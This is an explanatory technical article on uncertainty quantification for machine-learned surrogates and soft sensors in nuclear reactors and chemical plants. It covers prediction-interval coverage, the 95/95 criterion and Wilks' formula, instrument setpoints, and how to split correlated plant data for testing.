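# Uncertainty quantification for learned surrogates and soft sensors in nuclear and process plants

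## What soft sensors and surrogates estimate, and what an error band claims

A soft sensor, also called a virtual sensor, is a model that estimates an unmeasured plant quantity from available measurements. A surrogate is a fast learned model that approximates a slow physics code or an experimental database. An engineer can train a surrogate on simulations and then use it as a soft sensor by feeding it live plant readings. "Learned" means that an algorithm fitted the model to examples, whereas the older practice was to derive a model from equations or fit a short formula.

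A soft sensor or surrogate returns a single estimate, say 541 °C, and users can't tell from that alone whether the true temperature is probably within 2 °C of it or within 20 °C. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) adds a range around the estimate and a probability that the true value lies inside it. In many uses of machine learning, people can soon check the estimate against the true value. In a reactor or a distillation column, they may have to wait hours or never find out, so they depend much more on the range being right.

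### Three quantities that plants have to estimate

Boiling water cools a hot surface well until the heat flux (power per unit of surface area) reaches a limit called the critical heat flux. At that point, boiling stops cooling the surface effectively and its temperature jumps. In a reactor, the surface is the metal cladding of a fuel rod, and the jump can make the rod fail. In *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) set out an international exercise in modelling critical heat flux for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. They chose it partly because the phenomena behind it are complex and still poorly understood, which leaves large uncertainties that restrict how reactors can operate.

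A draft report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on models of this boiling transition describes two common mechanisms. Departure from nucleate boiling is chiefly a concern in pressurised-water reactors, where the coolant is mostly liquid. Bubbles grow on the cladding and detach, and cooler liquid replaces them, which carries heat away quickly. When liquid can no longer reach the surface, probably because bubbles crowd it, vapour covers the rod and the temperature rises steeply. Dryout is mostly a concern in boiling-water reactors, where a thin film of liquid coats the rod while steam and droplets flow past. Evaporation and the drag of the steam remove liquid from the film, droplets landing on it put some back, and dryout occurs when the film is gone. The temperature rise is usually milder because steam and droplets still cool the rod, but a rod that stays dry long enough will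 also fail.

The critical heat flux can be measured only by reaching it, so no gauge in a working reactor reads it. Experimenters measure it in test rigs by raising the power until the temperature jumps. For the reactor, analysts use a code to compute the local flow from the inlet conditions and the power, then give the result to a critical-heat-flux model. They divide the predicted critical flux by the actual local flux, and the ratio has to stay above 1. The NRC's example is a small bundle of 25 rods with 36 flow channels, each divided into 48 heights, which gives 1,728 predictions. The location with the smallest ratio sets the margin, and a model that is good on average can still be wrong there.

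Learned models have improved the predictions. The public database behind the exercise holds 24,579 measurements in vertical heated tubes, gathered over about 60 years. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard lookup table has a root-mean-square error of 36% on this database, and cites earlier machine-learning work that reduced it to 12%. An error of 12% is still a lot to leave unexplained in a safety margin.

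Radiation, heat and narrow passages keep durable probes out of the channels between fuel rods in a reactor core. In *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reconstruct the temperature, coolant speed and turbulence fields on a cross-section of such a channel. Its inputs are the power profile along the rod, the inlet temperature and the inlet speed. A detailed flow simulation can take hundreds of seconds, whereas the network takes under a millisecond. Its mean errors were 0.27% for temperature, 2.2% for speed and 4.2% for turbulent energy.

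Those percentages measure error relative to a simulation, which supplied both the training and test data. The inputs also stayed within 10% of their central values. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated error bands for a simulated compact heat exchanger, but not for the reactor-channel result.

In a chemical plant, the estimated quantity is often the composition of a product. A laboratory can measure it well, but somebody has to draw a sample and analyse it while the column keeps running. *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* (2026) argues for soft sensors in chemical and biotechnological processes because automatic control needs a value immediately to correct a disturbance. The inputs may be temperatures, pressures and flows, or a whole optical spectrum. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) gives the example of a soft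 sensor for the production of ultra-low-sulphur diesel. Unlike the reactor quantities, composition estimates can eventually be checked against laboratory results, though these are infrequent and arrive late.

### What the interval promises

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the next true value with a stated probability. Cazzola and colleagues write the requirement as

$$P\big(Y_{N+1} \in C(X_{N+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

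Here $X_{N+1}$ stands for a new set of inputs and $Y_{N+1}$ for the true value that goes with it. $C$ is the rule that draws the interval, built from $N$ earlier examples, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of misses. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the result is a 95% interval. Coverage is the fraction of true values that do fall inside their intervals. (Many papers label such a band a "95% confidence interval". Strictly, that term belongs to a range for a fixed quantity such as an average, and such a range is usually narrower than one for the next single value.)

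The probability in the formula runs over the inputs as well as the true values. It therefore describes marginal coverage, an average over all operating conditions in the proportions in which they occur. Conditional coverage is the coverage at one given condition, or within one regime:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

An operator in the middle of a disturbance needs this stronger property, and marginal coverage does not imply it.

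In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) tested methods on synthetic data scattered around a smooth curve. The standard deviation of the scatter is 0.1 at both ends of the input range and rises steadily to 1.0 in the middle. One method draws a band of the same width everywhere, which was too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. If the scatter is normally distributed, we can calculate from their set-up that a constant half-width of 1.3 covers 95% of the points overall but only about 81% in the middle, where 95% coverage needs a half-width of 1.96. At the ends it covers practically all the points, and a half-width of 0.2 would be enough for 95%.

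Critical heat flux has a similar structure for physical reasons. Cazzola and colleagues note that departure from nucleate boiling and dryout have very different statistical profiles, so an error band that is right on average across both may be too narrow for one and too wide for the other.

A band can easily achieve coverage by being very wide. One that runs from the freezing point of the coolant to the melting point of the cladding will cover every temperature a fuel rod normally reaches, but it is too wide to be useful for running a plant. Of two intervals with the same coverage, the narrower one is better. Wu and colleagues ask for bands that have enough coverage, are no wider than that coverage needs, and are wide wherever the model is outside its training data. Bands should also be wider where the error is larger. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation*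 (2025), which builds a process soft sensor on a large language model, shows narrow bands where the predicted curve fits well and wider ones where it fits badly. That is a good sign, but it is not evidence of coverage, since a band can widen where the error grows and still be half as wide as it should be.

Three groups of people in the same plant use the word "calibration" differently. A technician calibrates an instrument by adjusting it against a reference. An analyst calibrates a physics code by tuning its parameters until the output matches measurements. A statistician calls uncertainty calibrated when stated confidence matches observed frequency, so that 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten. A soft sensor can take its input from a perfectly adjusted thermocouple and still have 90% intervals that contain the true value only 70% of the time. A "calibration set",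 in the statistician's sense, is a set of examples with known true values that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to set interval widths.

### Where a learned model's error comes from

Wu and colleagues list five sources of error, most of which are present in their own example, the SAFARI-1 research reactor in South Africa. The models predict the neutron flux at a given height along a fuel assembly from the position of the control rods. The training data come from scans of copper wires that operators irradiated in the core.

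Noise in the training data is the most familiar source of uncertainty. The wire measurements have a statistical error of about 7%, and small errors in placing the wire or the control rods may add to it. The predictions of a model trained on such data remain uncertain even where there are many examples.

A model has to interpolate across gaps in its training data and extrapolate beyond the data's range. In the SAFARI-1 records, the control rods covered only about 100 mm of a 600 mm range, and covered it unevenly. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025) presented the first results of the critical-heat-flux exercise, for 48 models from 31 institutions. The training data came from tubes at most 16 mm across, and accuracy fell markedly on blind data from wider tubes. The models' predictions also differed widely from one another wherever measurements were missing, including at points inside the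 overall range of the data. A check that each input lies between its training minimum and maximum would not have flagged those interior points.

An architecture is imperfect when it is too simple to follow the data, or so complex that it also fits the noise. The last source is random training. A neural network starts from random weights, and training may settle in any of many local minima, so the same network trained twice on the same data gives two slightly different models.

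Wu and colleagues say that usually only the combined effect of these sources can be quantified. They still attempt a rough diagnosis by comparing two quite different learned models. For one SAFARI-1 position the models gave nearly the same curve, and the team took noise to be the main source of error. For another the curves diverged, and the team suspected architecture and training. The reasoning is sensible, and disagreement does show that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models trained on the same records can share a mistake.

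All five sources lie in the model and its training data, but a soft sensor in service has another in its inputs. If a flow meter drifts, the model receives a plausible but false reading and may return a narrow error band around a wrong estimate.

### Two vocabularies for uncertainty

Nuclear engineers and machine-learning researchers both sort uncertainty into "aleatory" (or "aleatoric") and "epistemic", but they mean different things by these terms. Yaseen and Wu (2022), in *Quantification of Deep Neural Network Prediction Uncertainties*, trace the confusion to the distinction between types and sources of uncertainty. Engineers separate the type, aleatory or epistemic, from the source, which may be an input parameter, the physics in the code, the numerical solution, the experiment, or the use of a surrogate. One source can have either type. For example, a material property may be uncertain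 because nobody has measured it well (epistemic) or because it varies from one piece to the next (aleatory). Many machine-learning researchers merge the two schemes, using "epistemic" to mean model uncertainty and "aleatory" to mean data uncertainty.

| Term | In nuclear engineering | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | Randomness in the physical system, which better data or models cannot reduce | Data uncertainty: randomness in the process that generates the data |
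| Epistemic | Lack of knowledge from any source, often given as bounds without probabilities | Model uncertainty: doubt about the fitted function, usually given as a distribution |
| Model uncertainty | Missing or wrong physics in the code | The same as epistemic |

Much of the confusion comes from two meanings of the word "model". The review *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that people who train networks on pictures of cats have little insight into the process that produced the pictures, so for them "the model" is the trained function itself. For an engineer, it is a description of the physics. Wu and colleagues mention a fuel code that cannot fully reproduce the burst of gas that fuel releases during a power transient. Training a surrogate on ten thousand more runs of that code can bring the machine-learning kind of epistemic uncertainty close to zero, but the engineer's model uncertainty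 stays the same because the code still lacks the same physics.

Defining "epistemic" uncertainty as whatever more data would reduce is unsafe, because the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) shows that adding a second input can lower the aleatoric part, because it separates cases that looked alike, and raise the epistemic part, because the same examples must cover a larger input space. A plant makes this trade when it installs an analyser on its feed stream and uses the reading as a model input.

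*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data need not reduce uncertainty, even when none of the uncertainty is random. In the case it constructs, all the uncertainty is about one hidden yes-or-no fact. No amount of the kind of data the model receives in service reduces that uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind removes it. Similarly, a plant engineer can find a thermocouple's constant offset by comparing it once with a reference instrument, but not by taking more readings from the thermocouple alone.

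Plainer names avoid most of this. Data uncertainty is the spread in the true value that remains once the inputs are known. Model uncertainty is doubt about the learned function itself, which more or better data would reduce, provided they are data of the right kind. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, in the form that Cazzola and colleagues give:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}(x) = \sigma^2_{\text{data}}(x) + \sigma^2_{\text{model}}(x)$$

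A prediction interval has to allow for both uncertainty about the function and noise in the plant. If it reflects only the first, it will be too narrow whenever the plant is noisy.

### Studying a code with a surrogate, and studying the surrogate

Engineers were quantifying the uncertainty of physics codes long before they had neural networks. The usual method is to vary the uncertain inputs, run the code for each combination and look at the spread of the results. That can take thousands of runs, which a slow code does not allow, so analysts train a surrogate on a limited number of runs and sample the surrogate instead. Wu and colleagues call this UQ *with* machine learning. The UQ *of* machine learning asks how far the surrogate itself is from the code. The total error splits accordingly:

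$$y_{\text{plant}} - \hat y = (y_{\text{plant}} - y_{\text{code}}) + (y_{\text{code}} - \hat y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the surrogate's output. Sampling the surrogate over the uncertain inputs explores part of the first bracket, the part due to those inputs. It gives no information about the second.

Wu and colleagues found that most earlier nuclear studies that used a learned surrogate in this way left out the second bracket, especially when the surrogate was a deep neural network. They cite only three examples of the few that included it. Studies based on Gaussian processes are an exception, because that method produces an error estimate with every prediction. The group based this finding on its reading of the literature and gives no count.

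The effect of leaving out the surrogate's error depends on how large that error is. Suppose the uncertain inputs give a computed temperature a standard deviation of 6 °C, and the surrogate's error relative to the code is independent, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{6^2+4^2} \approx 7.2$ °C, and the half-width of a 95% interval grows from about 12 °C to about 14 °C. If the surrogate's error had a standard deviation of 1 °C, the change would be negligible. An analyst who never measures the surrogate's error cannot tell which case applies. In both cases, the interval still omits the error from physics that the code lacks.

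### An invented sensor for worked numbers

The illustrative sensor is invented: no plant has it, and its figures come from no study. It estimates the outlet temperature of a reactor's hot channel, the one whose coolant leaves the core hottest, from the core power, the coolant flow and the inlet temperature. The limit is 550 °C and the present estimate is 541 °C. (Water-cooled reactors run much cooler than this; the numbers would suit a sodium-cooled one.)

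The display shows an estimated coolant temperature of 541 °C, which is 9 °C below the limit of 550 °C. If the upper end of the prediction interval is 6 °C above the estimate, at 547 °C, the whole interval is below the limit. If it is 12 °C above, at 553 °C, the coolant may already be over the limit. A good coverage record over the past year would be little evidence of coverage this close to the limit if the plant spent most of that year well below 541 °C.

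## Setting the coverage the plant needs

For the coolant estimated at 541 °C, only the upper end of the interval matters for safety, because coolant hotter than the estimate may damage the fuel, while cooler coolant only reduces the plant's output. With most plant limits, errors in one direction are similarly more dangerous. For a maker of ultra-low-sulphur diesel, the dangerous error is underestimating the sulphur, and for a reactor analyst it is overestimating the critical heat flux. Before choosing a UQ method, engineers have to decide which direction of error is dangerous, how often they can accept it, and how strong the evidence for that rate must be.

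### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A two-sided 95% interval misses 5% of true values, some above it and some below. A one-sided 95% upper bound has no lower end, so all of the 5% it misses lie above it. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the two-sided interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 5.9 °C, on each side of the estimate, while the one-sided bound is 1.645 standard deviations, or 4.9 °C, above it. An engineer who needs protection on only one side but uses the two-sided interval loses about 1 °C of margin.

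When errors are skewed, a two-sided 95% interval can have the right coverage and still put nearly all its misses on the dangerous side. The true value may then be above the interval almost 5% of the time instead of 2.5%, so a developer who needs an upper bound should build and test that bound directly. Acceptance limits in nuclear safety analysis are one-sided, and *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, describes one-sided bounds as the most efficient way to check them.

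### Realistic calculations with a stated uncertainty

A reactor's safety case includes accident calculations whose results must stay within limits. One such accident is a loss of coolant, in which a pipe breaks and emergency pumps have to keep the core cool. US rules from January 1974 limited the calculated cladding temperature for this accident to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and prescribed pessimistic assumptions for the calculation. These assumptions served in place of an error band, because if each one raises the calculated temperature, the true temperature should be lower.

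Later research showed how pessimistic the answers were. According to the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the cladding in a real accident would be much cooler than the prescribed method predicted. The old method also restricted how some plants could operate and kept engineers busy with assumptions they knew to be unphysical. In September 1988 the NRC amended the rule to allow realistic, or "best-estimate", models. Applicants who used them had to quantify the uncertainty and show a "high probability" that the results would stay within the limits. This approach is called best-estimate-plus-uncertainty (BEPU) analysis.

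Under best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU), a model should predict the mean of the data rather than a bound, and a separate uncertainty estimate provides the conservatism. The NRC also expects that estimate to grow when analysts use a model outside the conditions its supporting data cover. Both requirements suit learned models, which usually estimate the mean and often have to extrapolate.

BEPU analyses have used surrogates from the start. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, gives an overview of the first BEPU method, CSAU (code scaling, applicability and uncertainty). Mendizábal Sanz recounts that in CSAU's first application, analysts replaced the slow accident code with a fitted formula in the seven inputs that most affected cladding temperature. They could run the formula as often as they liked, but it added its own error. The acceptance criterion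 that Mendizábal Sanz gives for surrogates omits this error because it is assumed to be small, an assumption that needs evidence when the surrogate is learned.

The German safety organisation GRS later went back to running the full code. It kept the number of runs manageable by using a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941 for factory quality control. Most nuclear methods came to use the same approach, and the use of surrogates declined.

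### The 95/95 criterion

The amended rule put no number on "high probability". Mendizábal Sanz reports that the NRC's 1989 guide settled on 95% but barely mentioned the uncertainty that comes from having only a limited number of runs. Regulators began to ask explicitly for a confidence level after Wilks' method had spread. The usual requirement is now the 95/95 criterion. If $U$ is an upper bound that an analyst calculates from a random sample $S$ of code runs, then

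$$P_S\big(\,P_Y(Y \le U) \ge 0.95\,\big) \ge 0.95$$

and $U$ must be below the limit. The inner probability is the fraction of all possible results $Y$ that $U$ covers. The analyst doesn't know this fraction, and another sample would have given a different $U$. The outer probability deals with that: at least 95% of the samples the analyst might have drawn would give a $U$ that covers enough.

NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007) applies the criterion to critical heat flux. There must be at least a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod in the core avoids the boiling transition during normal operation and the disturbances expected during the plant's life. The analysis must include instrument errors. An applicant may instead show that at least 99.9% of the rods avoid the transition, which would allow up to 50 rods to undergo it in a core of 50,000.

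The ratio of predicted critical flux to actual flux has to stay well above 1 because the prediction may be too high. An NRC evaluation describes XNB, a correlation (a short formula fitted to data) that the fuel supplier Exxon tested against 714 measurements. Exxon proposed a minimum ratio of 1.17 to satisfy 95/95, compared with 1.30 for the correlation it was then using. A ratio of 1.17 lets the hottest rod run at 85% of its predicted critical flux, and a ratio of 1.30 at 77%. If both correlations predicted the same critical flux, the rod could deliver 11% more power under the newer one, which is why operators value a narrower band if the evidence supports it.

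Chemical plants usually set the target differently, using the functional-safety standard IEC 61511, which grades an automatic safety function by its average probability of failing when the plant needs it. That probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at the lowest grade, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 at the next. If a function relied on a soft sensor's upper bound and failed whenever the true value was above it, a 5% miss rate would use up half of the lowest grade's 1-in-10 limit and would rule out the next grade.

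### Why 59 runs are enough

Suppose an analyst draws every uncertain input at random from its distribution, runs the code, and repeats this $n$ times. Let $q$ be the value that 95% of all possible results lie below. Each run has a 0.95 chance of landing below $q$, and since the runs are independent, the chance that all of them do is $0.95^n$. Only in that case is the largest result too low to serve as the bound. The analyst therefore needs

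$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

which means 59 runs. This is Wilks' formula in its simplest form. The shape of the distribution does not enter the argument, and neither does the number of uncertain inputs, so 59 runs are enough for five inputs or for fifty.

The largest of 59 results may be a freak that lies above the limit. An analyst who wants to discard it and use the second largest has to make more runs. The second largest is too low if no run lands above $q$, or if exactly one does:

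$$0.95^n + n\,(0.05)\,(0.95)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

With 59 runs, the left side is about 0.20, so the confidence is only 80%. The left side falls to 0.052 with 92 runs and just under 0.05 with 93. Using the third largest value requires 124 runs.

The analyst has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose the design is borderline, with 5% of results above the limit. If the analyst makes 59 runs, and adds 34 more to use the second largest result when exactly one of the 59 is above the limit, the chance of passing at either stage is 7.5% rather than 5%.

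A two-sided interval from the smallest result to the largest also needs 93 runs. Mendizábal Sanz gives 146 runs for a stricter version that limits the misses at each end to 2.5%.

The criterion is stricter than the basic conformal guarantee, which applies only to average coverage. The largest of $n$ results covers, on average, a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of outcomes. Nineteen runs therefore give 95% average coverage, but a particular bound from 19 runs has only a 62% chance of covering at least 95% of outcomes. With 59 runs, the average coverage is 98.3%.

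The same count applies to a soft sensor's measured errors. If a developer collects 59 independent cases in which the true value later became known, the largest underestimate is a 95/95 bound on future underestimates under the same conditions. A laboratory that analyses one sample a day takes about two months to supply them. If the plant needs the bound to hold separately in four operating regimes, it needs 59 cases from each.

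### What the count assumes

Multiplying the 0.95s together is valid only if the draws are random and independent. Fifty-nine readings taken a minute apart in a steady plant are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent draws. Evenly spaced code runs, which are often used to train surrogates, are not random draws either.

The draws must also come from the right distributions. Yao, Yee and Lien (2026), in *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification*, note that analysts often infer these distributions from sparse experiments, expert judgement, or correlations that may not apply to a whole-system transient. If the assumed distributions are too narrow, the 59 results bunch together and the bound is too low, even though the stated confidence is still 95%.

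Analysts set some inputs deliberately instead of sampling them at random. For example, they search for the pipe-break size with the worst consequences and use it in every run. For variables that the operating licence restricts, such as reactor power, Mendizábal Sanz advises using the licensed limit or giving substantial probability to values near it, because the analysis has to cover everything the plant is allowed to do. A soft sensor's developer similarly has to choose whether to test it on typical operation or on the full range of permitted operation.

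Wilks' formula bounds the code's output, so it does not cover the error from physics that the code lacks. Analysts have to estimate that error from experiments and add it to the bound.

### Criticisms of 95/95

Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that a repeated analysis often gives a higher bound. They drew 58 values (one short of the usual 59) from a distribution with a known 95th percentile of 27.7, and the largest was about 45. They then repeated the draw 1,000 times. The largest value in each repeat ranged from 22.6 to 132 and was above 45 in 224 of them. They concluded that plants need a larger safety margin to compensate.

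However, the bound only has to exceed 27.7, and in their experiment it did so in 949 of 1,000 cases, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The experiment supports the formula and is evidence only against treating the bound as a worst case. Mendizábal Sanz argues that it can be acceptable for 5% of results to lie above the bound, because the analysis contains other margins. Regulators choose accidents more severe than the rest of their category, set limits well short of actual damage, and review codes that keep some pessimistic assumptions. This argument is reasonable for accident analysis, but it doesn't automatically apply to a soft sensor, which estimates the plant's actual state and may have no such margins.

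Because results vary between samples, an analyst can also cheat by running several sets and reporting only one that passes. If 5% of results lie above the limit, a single set of 59 runs has a 4.8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten sets passes is 39%. Mendizábal Sanz suggests that the regulator either impose the seed, the number that starts the random generator, or check that it came from an automatic process outside the analyst's control.

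Other critics find the method too cautious. In *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) compared the 59-run bound with the true 95th percentile for a normally distributed result. The percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and they put the bound at 2.313, about 41% farther above the mean. Analysts can reduce the excess with more runs or by justifying an assumption about the distribution. If the results are normal, for example, the sample mean plus 2.02 sample standard deviations is also a 95/95 bound from 59 runs. Mendizábal Sanz points out that a regulator may welcome the extra caution, but concedes that a more efficient method would give better knowledge of the percentile. Both complaints, that the bound is unstable and that it is usually too high, arise because the largest of 59 values depends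 on a single extreme run.

When a plant has several limits, two quantities that each stay within their limits 95% of the time may both do so only 90% of the time. Pál and Makai therefore count a run as a success only if it meets every limit, and judge safety from the number of successes. They present this "sign test" as an alternative to 95/95, but for a single limit it uses the same binomial arithmetic, in which 59 successes out of 59, or 92 out of 93, are enough. Mendizábal Sanz handles several limits within Wilks' method by dividing each result by its limit and keeping the largest ratio from each run. If that ratio stays below 1 in all 59 runs, the plant meets all its limits together at 95/95.

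### From an uncertainty to a setpoint

A protection system acts when a reading reaches its setpoint. Because the reading may be wrong, engineers place the setpoint some distance before the limit it protects. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) reports that inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions had caused problems in operating plants. It endorses the method in the International Society of Automation's standard *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018).

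The starting point is the analytical limit, the value at which the safety analysis assumes that protective action begins. Engineers then work out the total channel uncertainty (the standard calls it "total loop uncertainty"), which is the combined error of everything between the process and the trip signal. For a limit that the plant must not exceed,

$$\text{setpoint} = \text{analytical limit} - \Big(\sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots} \; + \; |b_1| + |b_2| + \dots\Big)$$

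where each $r$ bounds a random, independent error and each $b$ bounds a bias, an error that keeps the same sign. Under the ISA standard, every random term has to be a 95/95 bound. If the data are too few for that, engineers must choose a bounding value, document the reasons for it, and treat it as a 95/95 term.

Independent errors are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares because their variances add. Suppose a temperature sensor contributes 3 °C of uncertainty and its electronics contribute 4 °C. The combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ °C, so an analytical limit of 550 °C gives a setpoint of 545 °C. Adding the two values directly would give 7 °C and a setpoint of 543 °C, which is more cautious than necessary because two independent errors are seldom both large in the same direction.

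If the 3 °C is instead a constant bias, so that the sensor always reads 3 °C low, it has no chance of cancelling the other error, and the allowance has to be 7 °C. When the display reaches 545 °C, the coolant is at 548 °C from the bias alone, or 552 °C if the sensor also reads 4 °C low from random error. If the random error is normal and 4 °C is its one-sided 95% bound, a setpoint of 545 °C lets the true temperature exceed 550 °C at the moment of the trip about 20% of the time, compared with 5% at 543 °C. An engineer who knows the size and sign of a bias can correct the reading instead, so the allowance is for biases known only to lie within some range.

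Errors with a shared cause fall between these cases. Two components calibrated against the same faulty reference tend to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 3 °C and 4 °C terms combine to about 6.1 °C.

If a learned model reads 3 °C low whenever the plant runs at part load, the error is a bias for as long as the part-load run lasts. Engineers should add it in full, even if the model's errors look random and average to zero over a year of mixed operation.

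Drift raises the same issue. The NRC gives the example of a transmitter that is calibrated every 24 months and whose maker specifies a drift of 0.25% of span per six months. Over the four periods, the total drift is 1% if it continues in one direction, or 0.5% by the root-sum-square rule if each period's drift is independent of the last. NRC staff and outside parties have long discussed which figure to use, and the staff have generally accepted drift evaluations that use statistical prediction. According to the ISA standard, the cautious choice depends on the purpose. The larger figure is cautious for a setpoint because it leaves more room before the limit, while the smaller figure is cautious for a calibration tolerance because a wide tolerance could hide an instrument that has begun to fail.

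## Choosing data to train, calibrate and test on

To get a 95/95 bound from 59 measured errors, a developer needs 59 cases that are independent of one another and were not used to train the model. Plant records rarely provide them. Consecutive readings closely resemble each other, many of the "true" values come from a simulator or an imperfect analyser, and the most dangerous conditions hardly ever occur.

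### What each set may influence

Developers divide their labelled data (cases with known true values) into at least three parts. They fit the model to the training set, usually holding back some of it as a "validation set" for choosing between versions and deciding when to stop training. They use the calibration set to determine the width of the prediction interval, and the test set to measure how often the resulting interval contains the true value.

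The width of a prediction interval can't be based on training errors, because the model was fitted to those cases and its errors on them are smaller than on new ones. The calibration cases can't also be used for testing, because a width chosen to cover 95% of them will do so however poorly it covers new cases.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, says developers must use test data only for assessment and must not let it affect model selection, preprocessing, stopping, calibration or thresholds. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), on diagnosing bearing faults, describes a common preprocessing mistake: computing the means and ranges for scaling from the whole dataset instead of from the training part. The 2026 guide also warns against reusing a test set. A developer who tries twenty versions and reports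 the one with the best test result has in effect used the test data to select the model.

### Why random rows mislead

The simplest way to divide a record is to assign its rows at random. Oktavian, Tunga and colleagues (2024) compared this with a stricter split in *Predicting BWR Criticality with Data-Driven Machine Learning Model*, using about 10,000 data points from four fuel cycles (the periods between refuellings) of a boiling-water reactor. Their network uses neutron detector readings and operating conditions to estimate criticality, a measure of how well the core can sustain the chain reaction.

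The model explained 97.6% of the variance in the true values on randomly chosen test rows. When the team trained it on cycles 20 and 23 and tested it on cycle 22, the figure fell to 63.7%, and the root-mean-square error was 3.6 times as large. If the errors were normally distributed with zero mean, a 95% error band based on the random split would cover only about 42% of the values in the unseen cycle.

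Some of that drop arose instead because cycle 23 supplied most of the training data, and the predictions for cycle 22 tended to follow cycle 23's course, too low at the start and too high near the end. But the plant's next cycle will also differ from its earlier ones, so the lower figure is the better guide, even though it rests on a single test cycle.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied their virtual sensor to the North Atlantic. It estimates sea-surface height, which none of its sensors measures, from 800 temperature and salinity readings. When they assigned days at random, every test day was within two days of a training day, and the error was 9.1%. When they trained on the first 610 days and tested on the last 60, leaving at least 61 days between the two sets, the error rose to 41.1%. Always predicting the training average gave about the same error (41.7%).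 The test covered only November and December, so the season may explain part of the increase.

Random splits are still common. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on detecting attacks on industrial control systems, calls them a recurring weakness because neighbouring sensor readings are so alike that near-duplicates end up in both the training and test sets. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) shuffled the tube measurements and kept 5% for testing. The team repeated the training 20 times with different random starts and samples, which shows how much the result depends on those random choices but not how the model would do on an experiment that contributed no training data.

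The right split depends on where the estimator will work. Random rows are a fair test for a model that only fills gaps in an existing record. Otherwise the developer should keep related readings together:

| Intended use | What to keep whole within one set |
|---|---|
| Later in the same campaign | Blocks of time, with gaps between sets |
| A new fuel cycle or production campaign | Entire cycles or campaigns |
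| A new test rig or channel shape | All measurements from one experiment |
| A new transient | All readings from one transient |

### What a correlated record is worth

Suppose each reading has a correlation $r$ with the one before it, and the correlation falls to $r^k$ for readings $k$ steps apart. The variance of the average of $n$ readings is then approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1} r^k\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

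where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single reading. Independent readings would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the correlated record is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent readings. For 10,000 readings with $r = 0.95$, this effective sample size is about 256.

Sampling faster over the same period doesn't increase the effective sample size. If those readings came once a minute, they span about a week. Logging every second for that week would give 600,000 rows, but the correlation between neighbouring rows would rise to about 0.9991, and the effective sample size would still be about 256.

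For a measured coverage, $r$ is the correlation between successive hits and misses, which is usually lower than the correlation between successive errors. If $r$ were 0.95, the standard error of a 95% coverage measured on 10,000 rows would be 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.2. A measured coverage of 93% would then be unremarkable, whereas with independent rows it would be strong evidence of a fault.

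Theory supports the concern. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive how measured coverage varies when the data are correlated in time, and show that it may not follow a normal distribution under very strong dependence. Average coverage seems to be less affected. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) reports a loss of coverage that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ and grows with the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its past.

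The formula also doesn't account for slow changes such as fuel burn-up, catalyst ageing and the seasons, which barely affect the correlation between neighbouring points. Oktavian and colleagues had about 10,000 points but only four examples for judging performance on a new fuel cycle.

### Cutting the record into blocks

Models for process data are usually trained on earlier data and tested on later data. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) does this with an industrial soft sensor, leaving the last part of the record unused until all tuning is finished. The weakness is that this last part may cover only one season or one product grade.

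Rotating the test block gives a broader check. *CNN-Based Locked Mode Detection and Prospects for Prediction Utilizing Density Fluctuation Signals* (2026) uses plasma discharges from the DIII-D fusion experiment, where discharges from the same day can resemble one another. The team put the discharges in chronological order, split them into ten groups and tested on each group in turn. Some models therefore train on data from after their test period, which makes the test less representative of future use.

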